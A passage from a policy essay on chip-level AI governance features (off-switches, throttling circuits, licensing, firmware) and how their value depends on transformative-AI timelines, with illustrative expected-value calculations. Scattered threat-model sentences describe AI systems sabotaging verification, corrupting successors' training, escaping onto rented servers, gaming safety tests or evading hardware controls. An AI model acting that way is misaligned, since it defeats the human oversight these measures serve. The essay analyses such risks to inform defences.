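A government in a hurry could therefore spend some of the time AI saves trying to break the feature. In the example above, AI brought the first chips forward by about 17 months. If designers spent six months attacking their own design, the chips would still ship in January 2029, a year earlier than without AI.

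Scher and Thiergart warn that if AI is used for this work, a system with goals of its own might sabotage the verification it is supposed to protect. A rival state would also have reason to distrust circuits designed by another country's AI, and might insist on checking them with its own AI.

### Who would put AI to work on governance

Chip firms have more profitable uses for AI than developing governance features. OpenAI and AMD measured their gains in power, performance and area, which matter directly to customers. People who can supervise the AI are also scarce. Huxiu reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know advanced chip-design software.

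Investors valued Ricursive, a start-up founded by the AlphaChip team, at $4 billion after an early funding round, according to Huxiu. Projects to develop flexHEG, the best-known design for a guarantee processor, had received about $4 million. This thousandfold gap suggests that most of the AI labour will go to commercial chip design, although a company's valuation isn't the same as money spent on research.

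Cheaper engineering could still help groups outside the chip companies. Petrie and Aarne's plan for a network card needs roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work. If AI did much of it, a charity or government agency could more easily pay for the rest. This would work for a network card or a sensor, but not for a feature inside Nvidia's chips, because chip companies keep most of their designs private.

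AI companies also have their own reasons to want safer hardware. Ho has called for kill switches in AI clusters and secure areas in processors because he worries that "the models are really devious" (TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*). A switch that protects OpenAI from its own models would require much of the same engineering as a governance feature, though it wouldn't be one if only OpenAI could use it. A regulator could later demand some control over the keys. OpenAI said in August that its second chip was deep in development and its third was taking shape, so the third may be the first that could realistically include such a switch.

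AI could also make governance harder by making chips easier to design. Anthropic is looking into designing its own chips, according to Axios, and Architect Labs wants to offer custom chips to software companies that have no large design team. A government would have to deal with more designers, even if most of them still used the same few factories. But if the government made the feature a condition of manufacture or sale, each designer would have a commercial reason to use its own AI to help develop it.

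## Whether control of chips still matters after transformative AI arrives

Even with AI's help, a new governance feature may not reach most chips until after transformative AI has arrived. If premise 5 is right, the feature will then be useless, because the outcomes that matter will already be settled. The relevant milestone here is automated AI research, which sets the deadline for limits on AI development.

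Whether control of chips still matters depends largely on whether AI research can speed up enormously using only the chips that exist at the time. If it can, the outcome could be decided within a few months. If faster progress needs more chips, change will take years, and whoever controls the chips will keep much of their influence.

### How the outcome could be settled within months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for sudden change. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model to develop its successor almost immediately, while new chips take years.

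Such an explosion could decide who holds power. Checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and could then refuse any limit on its own chips or rewrite the rules to bind only its rivals. People might also lose control of the AI itself. A misaligned system that did most of the research could corrupt the training of its successors, or keep running on machines its operator doesn't control.

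Chan and colleagues estimate the speed using r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Each doubling of software quality then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Earlier research on three areas of AI put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using averages from that research, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take:

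4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months

By then, AI would be improving more than ten times as fast as it is now, and could make a year's worth of current progress in roughly five weeks.

This estimate is very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed number of chips. And the calculation ignores any shortage of computing power, so it doesn't show whether chips would be a bottleneck.

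An intelligence explosion would also make small amounts of computing power more dangerous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At ten times that pace, it would fall by two-thirds about every five weeks. After six months, a training run that once needed 100,000 chips would need only about 400, and governments would be very unlikely to find every group of 400 chips.

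In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a companion to their work on retrofits, Aarne and Petrie (2025) reply that the developers with the most chips would still be ahead and could use their stronger AI to defend against weaker systems, so rules need to cover only the frontier as it advances. This is plausible for threats such as hacking, where attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, but less reassuring for biology. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

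### Computing power as a workforce

The case against premise 5 starts from the fact that AI workers run on chips. However good the software is, the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once and how fast they work.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

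Leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers. If the central estimate is right, a government able to switch off half of OpenAI's chips could remove the equivalent of 10 million researchers.

Defenders of export controls make a similar argument about countries. If the United States keeps ten times as much computing power as China, it can run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models are equally good. It would probably also have better models, so each agent would do more.

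Owning chips gives leverage because renters need the owner's consent, although sceptics of chip policy argue that ownership matters little when anyone can rent. The US government could probably stop the large American cloud companies from serving Chinese customers, and in a conflict any government could seize the chips on its own territory. That leverage would last for as long as AI needs chips, which could be long after transformative AI arrives.

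The number of chips is an imperfect measure of labour. Ten times as many agents won't do ten times as much useful work if they duplicate each other's efforts. A country with a tenth of the computing power could also run just as many agents if its software were ten times as efficient. The argument is therefore strongest if no country gets far ahead in software, but an intelligence explosion might produce such a lead.

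### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to do experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to test it. If 100 times as many researchers share the same chips for experiments, they might make much faster progress, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists would ask whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. For example, a larger team might learn as much from smaller experiments by choosing them more carefully. They are complements if extra labour helps little without extra computing power, just as a bakery with one oven gains little from hiring more bakers.

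The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Labour and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A simple model gives them equal weight:

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both starting at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), the simple model behind Cotra's estimate that tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. The table shows the factor by which research output would grow if labour increased and computing power stayed the same.

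| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research output. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that human researchers could have started one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this condition fairly implausible.

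### Why the estimates conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy much more computing per employee when its price falls, that suggests computing and staff are substitutes.

The first model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make labour and computing power strong substitutes. The second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and computing power perfect complements.

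The two models use the same data but are based on different assumptions about what research needs. In the first, research needs raw computing power, which became much cheaper. In the second, it needs experiments close to the size of the largest AI models, and those models grew so quickly that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that more staff could not replace the experiments.

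The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI may get better at this. But some improvements help much less at small scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small gains when they use little.

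With only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, the data are too thin to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. That would mean experiments used nine times as much computing power as final training, although the two sources may define research differently.

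Work in 2026 has not resolved the conflict. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a newer model but leaves bottlenecks in experiments to future research.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated whether AI progress already speeds itself up. They assumed that research effort and the efficiency of AI software have both been tripling each year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those seven points must in turn roughly triple research effort, so each point must make research at least 15% more productive.

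They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since AI coding agents came into use. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. But they think the figure is rising and could soon pass the threshold. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' 17 months, which start only once AI does all the research.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration could end. If training has two steps that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them, then eliminating the cost of that step would only double overall efficiency. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case power outside the AI industry would shift more slowly.

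AI companies could do a lot to settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

A very fast software explosion would take place almost entirely on chips already in data centres, because there would be no time to make many more. A governance feature could slow it only if the feature were already on those chips. So if research labour can replace experiments, firmware measures become more valuable and chips with new built-in features less so.

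### What governments could do with the features afterwards

Some uses of governance features would become important only after transformative AI arrives. The most ambitious is to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart sketch two ways such an agreement might come about. In one, an AI escapes, copies itself onto rented servers, and launches a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The two governments then agree to slow down. In the other, an American company automates almost all remote work, and China threatens war if the United States goes further. Inspectors then mainly monitor American chips, because the United States has about 80% of the world's total. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, argues that research on verification now could make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security concerns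 they raise.

Aarne and Petrie describe how governments could use chips with guarantee processors, if only a few were available, to test finished models and produce results that a rival could trust. The chips could also keep a verifiable record of a dangerous incident, such as an AI's attempt to game its safety tests. Without proof, a rival might dismiss a warning about the incident as a trick to slow its progress.

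With enough of these chips, each bloc could have the power to disable many of the others' chips by withholding operating licences, which could give the countries that were behind some protection. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't expect anyone to use this veto regularly, but it would give a country that was behind leverage to demand that the leader slow down or share its technology. The leader would have to accept the arrangement while it was still worried about its rivals, because it might see little reason to once it was far ahead.

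Chip controls could also limit how many copies of an AI can run. A chip could block the transfer of a model to any device that lacks the feature, and licences could limit the total computing power available to the model. But this limit would have to become stricter over time. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running AI at a given level of ability falls 9- to 900-fold a year. Even at the low end, and after allowing for cheaper hardware, the same chips could run about six times as many copies a year later.

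A chip can't reliably block malicious use, because whether a use is malicious usually depends on what someone does with the result. Searching software for weaknesses, for example, looks the same whether the user plans to fix them or exploit them.

### Slowing chips without switching them off

In an emergency, a government might want to slow AI systems while it investigates. Withholding operating licences of the kind Petrie designed would be a crude way to do this, because it stops the whole chip, and only after the owner has used up any stored licences.

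In July 2026, Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, with two colleagues at Princeton University, proposed circuits that would slow AI by degrees. The circuits restrict how quickly a chip can use its own memory. The team compared many options in a simulation of Nvidia's A100 and chose four, which affect different parts of an AI's work:

| Restriction | Slowdown when reading a prompt | Slowdown when writing an answer |
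|---|---|---|
| Cut the shared on-chip memory to an eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Make that memory eight times slower to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Let that memory send data an eighth as often | 66% | 19% |
| Cut access to each core's local memory to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

A government that wanted to slow both a model's reading of prompts and its writing of responses would need to combine restrictions. Each restriction would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number for such a chip. In simulations of prompt reading, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second at the A100's clock speed.

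The restrictions also affected most other programs much less. Of the six the team tried, including scientific and graphics programs, only one slowed substantially, a physics simulation that relies heavily on local memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything. With the restrictions, a data centre could slow its AI and keep many other services running.

This is still an early design. Ma and Forzani tested it on programs that run models, not on training. They also assume nobody can alter the circuits inside the chip, which a hostile state might try to do. The order to slow down would have to carry a valid digital signature and reach the chip, even if the owner or the AI tried to block it. The circuits also have to be built into new chips, so they would take as long to spread as any other integrated feature.

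Slowing AI by 80% might also have less effect than it seems. If OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, they could still do the work of 4 million afterwards. The slowdown could allow more time for an investigation, but it would not bring AI research back to a human pace.

### Two years late, if power is settled within months

Suppose a feature that can stop or slow chips reaches half of the world's computing power 24 months after AI automates AI research. If progress follows Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace of research will have increased tenfold by month 17. Extending the formula gives infinite progress by about month 19. That can't happen, but it suggests that the decisive changes would come before month 24.

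The feature would then do almost nothing to limit the leader. A country or company that far ahead could ignore the rules, and its AI might find a way around the hardware. If people had lost control of the AI, there might be no one able to order a slowdown.

The feature could even do harm if the leader left its own chips unrestricted and used the feature to hold everyone else back. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could similarly abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every domestic company except a favoured one.

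### Two years late, if change takes several years

AI could take years to change the world even after AI research is fully automated. New technologies need physical experiments, supply chains and sometimes regulatory approval, and AI can't speed all of these up equally. Progress would also be slower if research needed more chips for experiments.

Suppose the important decisions remain open for six years after arrival. The feature would miss the first two, when governments would have to rely on firmware and inspections, but could help for the other four. If computing power doubles every nine months and all new chips have the feature, its reach would grow as follows:

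| Months after arrival | Coverage | Computing power left if covered chips stop | Left if covered chips slow by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 33 | 75% | 25% | 40% |
| 45 | 90% | 10% | 28% |

So within four years of arrival, governments could remove most of the world's AI labour in an emergency. They could also limit how many copies of a dangerous model run on covered chips, even if a developer trained it before the feature existed. In this case, premise 5 is mostly false.

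The early figures overstate the effect, because owners could move their most important work to old chips that lack the feature. At month 24, a company with half its computing power on old chips could keep its AI research running on them and let less urgent work slow down. The feature would become much more useful once there were too few old chips to do this.

### Two years late, if governments negotiate a pause

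A late feature would be most valuable if governments had already agreed to pause. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of chips and allow one to two years to develop the verification technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes starting with existing conditions and introducing restrictions in stages.

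At first, inspectors could enforce the pause by making sure that any chips they couldn't check stayed off. If the feature arrived two years into a ten-year pause, it would still be useful for the other eight. Governments could safely switch more chips back on and might need fewer inspectors. They could also raise coverage without waiting for new chips, by shutting down chips that lack the feature. If half of all computing power had the feature, shutting down nine-tenths of the rest would raise coverage among the running chips to 91%, but would take 45% of the world's computing power offline.

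Someone might try to train a forbidden model on ordinary computers instead. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even though it used advanced AI chips. It cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. Better algorithms would lower that share over a long pause, though, and the plan assumes computing power will remain trackable for only about ten years.

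Friedman makes a more basic objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Monitoring can help show whether a country is breaking the agreement, but it can't give the country a reason to stay in as its leaders and relative power change. A chip feature that only verified compliance would not provide that reason.

A feature that enforced the rules could help to some extent. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large majority, have signed them. A government that changed its mind could not lift the rules on its existing chips by itself. It could start making chips without the feature, but if its computing power doubled every nine months, the new chips would take nine months to match the total computing power of the old ones. Other countries would have that long to respond.

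The same protection could backfire. If every member had to sign each update, a state that secretly found a flaw that freed its own chips could block the fix. It would then be the only state free to race ahead. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this alone might lead major powers to reject such an agreement.

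## How the value of chip governance changes with beliefs about timing

It is better to estimate how much good a governance feature would do for each possible arrival date, and weight each estimate by how likely that date is, than to ask whether the feature will be "too late." A feature that arrives two years after transformative AI might be useless or might still do a lot of good. One that arrives in time could cover too few chips, or a determined owner could defeat it.

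### The formula

expected value = Σ P(t) × C(t) × E(t) × S(t) − cost

The symbol Σ means that the four terms are multiplied for each possible arrival date t and the results added up.

- **P(t)** is the probability that AI arrives at t. "Arrival" has to mean the same milestone throughout, such as automated AI research.
- **C(t)** is coverage at that date.
- **E(t)** is effectiveness, the chance that the feature works against the people it is meant to restrain. It will be higher against a cloud company than against a state.
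- **S(t)** is the stakes, or how much good a perfect feature on every chip would do if AI arrived at t. This differs from how dangerous AI would be. If events moved too fast for anyone to use the feature, the danger could be enormous and S(t) close to zero.
- **Cost** includes design, manufacture, any loss of performance and the risk of abuse, in the same units as the stakes.

If S(t) is 1 for every date, a value of 0.30 means 30% of what a perfect feature on every chip would achieve.

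### An illustrative example

Suppose work on an integrated feature starts in January 2027, the first chips with it ship in mid-2029, and every new chip has it from then on. That allows 30 months for the redesign, which is within the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne estimate. If the installed base doubles every 10 months, the coverage formula gives the share of it with the feature as 0 at the end of 2028, 87.5% at the end of 2031 and 99.8% at the end of 2036.

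Three people disagree about which of those dates is most likely. They agree that the integrated feature would work 80% of the time, and that a firmware measure could be on all chips from the end of 2027 but would work only 30% of the time. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The table leaves out costs, and the stakes are the same for every date.

| Belief | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | Expected coverage | Value of integrated feature | Value of firmware |
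|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 25% | 35% | 40% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Late | 10% | 25% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

For the early belief, expected coverage is 0.6 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 0.998 = 0.37. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.29.

The person with the early belief sees a 60% chance that transformative AI will arrive before any chip has the integrated feature. That person still values the feature almost as highly as firmware, because in the other 40% of cases it is on nearly every chip and works much better than firmware. The other two people value the feature about twice as highly as firmware, or more.

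The example is generous to firmware, because the owners of smuggled chips would refuse the update.

### What changes the ranking

A small change to the early belief would reverse the order. If the chance of arrival at the end of 2028 fell from 60% to 58%, with the remaining probability divided in the same proportions, the integrated feature would rank higher.

To match firmware, the integrated feature would have to work 81% of the time under the early belief, but only 43% under the middle one and 35% under the late one. So the common guess that new chips would be far more secure matters most to people who expect transformative AI soon.

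The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the value of the integrated feature.

| Assumption | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chips ship a year earlier | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Chips ship a year later | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Half the stakes depend on coverage two years after arrival | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Only 60% of new chips have the feature from 2032 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
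| The feature is useless below 90% coverage | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

The fourth row relaxes the assumption that only coverage at the moment AI arrives matters. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, coverage is zero at that point but 71% two years later, so the calculation uses the average, about 36%. Under the early belief, this raises expected coverage from 0.37 to about 0.60, and the integrated feature becomes clearly better than firmware.

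The fifth row represents Ansari's pessimistic case, in which a few firms dominate chipmaking only until around 2032. The value of firmware would also fall, to between 0.22 and 0.28, because new manufacturers could leave it out.

The last row is closer to what a treaty needs. Coverage passes 90% in spring 2032, so if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2031, the feature misses the threshold by about three months and has no value. Firmware would also be worth much less than 0.30 under a treaty, because a state could attack it.

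Effectiveness may also fall over time, since attackers will have better AI in 2036 than in 2031. But under the late belief, the integrated feature would still beat firmware even if it worked only 20% of the time by 2036, provided firmware still worked 30% of the time.

### Reasons to give early dates more weight

So far, we have assumed that the same level of protection is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Researchers have debated whether people trying to reduce AI risks should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early or late, and their arguments apply to the stakes term. Most of this work is about careers and donations, so it only partly applies to chip governance.

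Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability suggests, because fewer people will have time to work on them. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. An extra hour is then ten times as valuable on a problem that will receive 1,000 hours as on one that will receive 10,000. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

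- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival;
- how well people can foresee what would help in the early case compared with the late one;
- how much total effort the late case will receive compared with the early one.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three factors, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, early arrival was only about a fifth as likely as later arrival, but an extra hour spent preparing for it was worth about three times as much.

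This result is fragile, so the reasoning is more useful than the numbers. The lowest guess for each ratio gives 0.12 and the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a second model, in which work done now attracts more people later. That model gave 0.66, so work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival. "Early" also meant within 20 years of 2015, which includes two of the three dates in the example here.

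Transformative AI may also be more dangerous if it arrives early. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that progress after AI research is automated would be faster if automation happens soon. That would give institutions less time to react and make it harder to use weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* adds that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the remaining risk may come from unusually early arrival.

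The opposite can hold if catastrophe is very likely. Delaney notes that people may then have a good chance of success only if AI comes late. For chip governance, this depends on whether anyone could use a feature effectively during a very fast transition.

None of these arguments makes a feature valuable before it exists. A redesign that ships in mid-2029 covers no chips at the end of 2028, so it has no value at that date, however much weight the date receives. Giving early dates more weight therefore favours firmware and inspections, or a faster redesign, over the mid-2029 one.

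### Reasons to give late dates more weight

The simplest reason is that long projects have time to produce results. The philosopher Toby Ord calls one version of this "serial depth". Some work has stages that people must complete in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra money at the end can't replace an early start. Ord was unsure how many years this effect covers, and noted that business examples seemed to involve a couple of years at most. Chips are a stronger case because designing, manufacturing and replacing them takes longer than that.

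But Ord also gives a reason to delay. People are "nearsighted" about distant problems, so specific research done too early may address the wrong problem and be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. For example, a chip designer could spend years on a meter for training runs and then find that most of the danger comes from running finished models.

The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought authors roughly estimated that such a future would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research were automated by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. A given reduction in takeover risk would then be worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the later case. Their estimate for 2045 was lower than for 2035 because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.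 They warn that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

They also suggest that people who already have the expertise to do useful work should probably focus on scenarios where transformative AI arrives early, while funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. By that reasoning, engineers who can write or test firmware today should do so, and a large chip programme is better suited to funders who can wait for results.

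In the example, these weights matter mainly to the person with the early belief:

- If the stakes are 1 for the end of 2028, 1.2 for 2031 and 1.4 for 2036, the integrated feature is worth 0.38 under the early belief and firmware 0.33, so the order reverses.
- If the stakes for the end of 2028 are doubled instead, firmware wins by 0.48 to 0.29.
- Under the middle belief, the end of 2028 would have to count more than 4.5 times as much as the other dates before firmware won. Under the late belief, it would have to count more than 14 times as much.

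### Planning for more than one date

Delaney acknowledges that, in theory, people should weigh every date by its likelihood, but tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of arriving. In the example, that is the end of 2028 for the early belief and the end of 2031 for the other two. The rule is convenient, but someone with the early belief who planned only for 2028 would build no integrated feature and lose its benefits in the other 40% of cases.

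Ord's *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with about a one-in-five chance that it would arrive within five years. On that estimate, a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to finish before transformative AI arrived.

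The same discount applies to chips. A feature that ships in mid-2029 loses 60% of its potential value under the early belief, 25% under the middle one and 10% under the late one. Partial coverage would reduce its value further. Forecast timelines have shortened since March, so many people would now use a larger discount than Ord did.

A government that couldn't decide between the three beliefs might give each a one-third chance. The integrated feature would then be worth 0.52, well above firmware's 0.30. But this average hides a 32% chance that transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, when the integrated feature would do nothing.

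Some governments might choose the option they would regret least. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, choosing the integrated feature alone forgoes the 0.30 that firmware would have provided. If it arrives at the end of 2036, choosing firmware alone forgoes about 0.50. A government minimising its largest regret would therefore choose the integrated feature, even if arrival in 2028 were 90% likely. Ignoring probability like this is hard to defend. In the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord counts choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a mistake. But the probabilities are guesses, so a government can reasonably want some protection in every case, which it can get by combining measures.

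### Paying to keep a choice open

A government can pay for the design of a governance feature now and decide later whether every chip should have it. Being able to decide later has a value of its own, called option value.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply this idea to AI policy in general. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the expertise and legal powers to regulate quickly if needed. Building that capacity takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably miss the best time to act. They think the stakes justify spending almost any amount of public money, even on measures with a 95% chance of being wasted, as long as those measures don't burden innovation.

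This supports chip design more clearly than mandatory features. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1% to 2% increase in data centre costs in typical circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with strong support from leaders. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, so even a 1% increase would be about $10 billion a year. They budgeted at most $100 million in total to develop a network-card retrofit.

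Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government will decide in January 2028 that it needs an integrated feature. The chips can ship in mid-2029 if designers start work in January 2027, but not until mid-2030 if they wait for the decision. Under the middle belief, shipping a year earlier is worth about 0.046 (0.56 − 0.52, with both figures rounded) if the government wants the feature. Multiplying by the 30% chance gives early design an expected value of about 0.014.

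If a perfect feature on every chip were worth $100 billion, the option would be worth about $1.4 billion. That is more than three times the roughly $400 million cost of bringing a whole leading chip to tape-out, although several firms would have to redesign their chips. A government that thinks there is only a 3% chance it will want the feature would value the option at $140 million, which might justify paying for research and a prototype but not much more.

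Early design work also shows whether the feature is worth making. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* expressed confidence that some version of a guarantee processor was feasible, but said researchers still had to find out whether it could be secure enough without making the chips much worse value, and recommended starting as soon as possible. If tests showed that the integrated feature in the example worked only 30% of the time, firmware would be better under all three beliefs, and the government could avoid billions of dollars in manufacturing costs.

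An unfinished design could also be useful. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand incomplete research to capable AI systems, which would otherwise rely more on their own judgement about what to pursue.

A stronger option is to put dormant features on chips in advance, as CNAS proposed. In an example from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a government might want to activate them after a leading AI company discovers that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems able to make biological weapons. But dormant features cost nearly as much as active ones. CNAS suggested that the US government could encourage firms to fund the research by promising better access to export markets if their chips met security requirements.

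The main objection is that governments may misuse an option once they have it. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who are given a new power might use it where it isn't needed, and rely on oversight by elected officials to prevent this. They mostly recommend milder measures, such as reporting rules, safety tests and better hiring, and left out a radical expansion of emergency powers because governments could abuse them. An off-switch on every AI chip is much closer to an emergency power than to a reporting rule, so the option is safer if the feature can only verify what chips do or if several parties control its keys.

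Option value can favour preparing for early arrival. Delaney points out that switching from early plans to late ones is easier than the reverse, because there is still time to make a new plan if AI is slow to arrive. Long projects whose steps must be done in order, such as an integrated feature, are an exception. If new evidence in 2028 showed that AI would arrive in 2030, there might still be time to write firmware, but new chips would have little time to come into wide use.

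### Which mix suits each belief

Firmware and integrated features can be used together. Suppose every chip has the firmware measure, newer chips also have the integrated feature, and each chip is only as effective as the better measure it has. The combined value is then 0.3 + 0.5 × expected coverage, because the integrated feature raises effectiveness from 30% to 80% wherever it is present. This gives 0.48 under the early belief, 0.65 under the middle one and 0.73 under the late one, which is better than either measure alone in each case.

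The useful question is then where to put extra effort. The table shows how much three improvements would add to the combined value.

| Improvement | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware works 40% of the time instead of 30% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Integrated feature works 90% of the time instead of 80% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated feature ships a year earlier | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

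**Under the early belief**, the priority is to deploy firmware, find its flaws and get new chips out quickly, even if they are less secure. Shipping a year earlier would be worthwhile even if the integrated feature's effectiveness fell from 80% to about 62%, but not if it fell much further. That favours a simple tamper-evident design over a tamper-proof one. Dropping the integrated feature would be a mistake unless its downsides outweighed the 0.18 it adds to firmware.

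**Under the middle belief**, most of the money should go to the integrated feature, with firmware providing protection until the new chips are widespread. Speed and security matter about equally, and a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises effectiveness by more than about 4.5 percentage points.

If transformative AI is expected to come late, security matters most. Firmware adds only 0.04 to what the integrated feature would achieve alone, so it is worth having if it is cheap. A designer could justify an extra year of testing even if it made the feature only a few percentage points more effective.

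The value of retrofits is harder to see in the example, because they are most useful between its dates. Suppose that by the end of 2029 half the chips without the integrated feature have a retrofit that works 60% of the time. Under all three beliefs, this adds less than 0.01, because the retrofits are too late for 2028 and new chips have mostly replaced the old ones by the end of 2031. But if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, when only 34% of computing power has the integrated feature, the retrofits add 0.10. They also add 0.02 to 0.04 under the same three beliefs if the new chips are two years late. Retrofits therefore make more sense for someone who expects transformative AI around 2029 or 2030, or who doubts that chip firms will cooperate.

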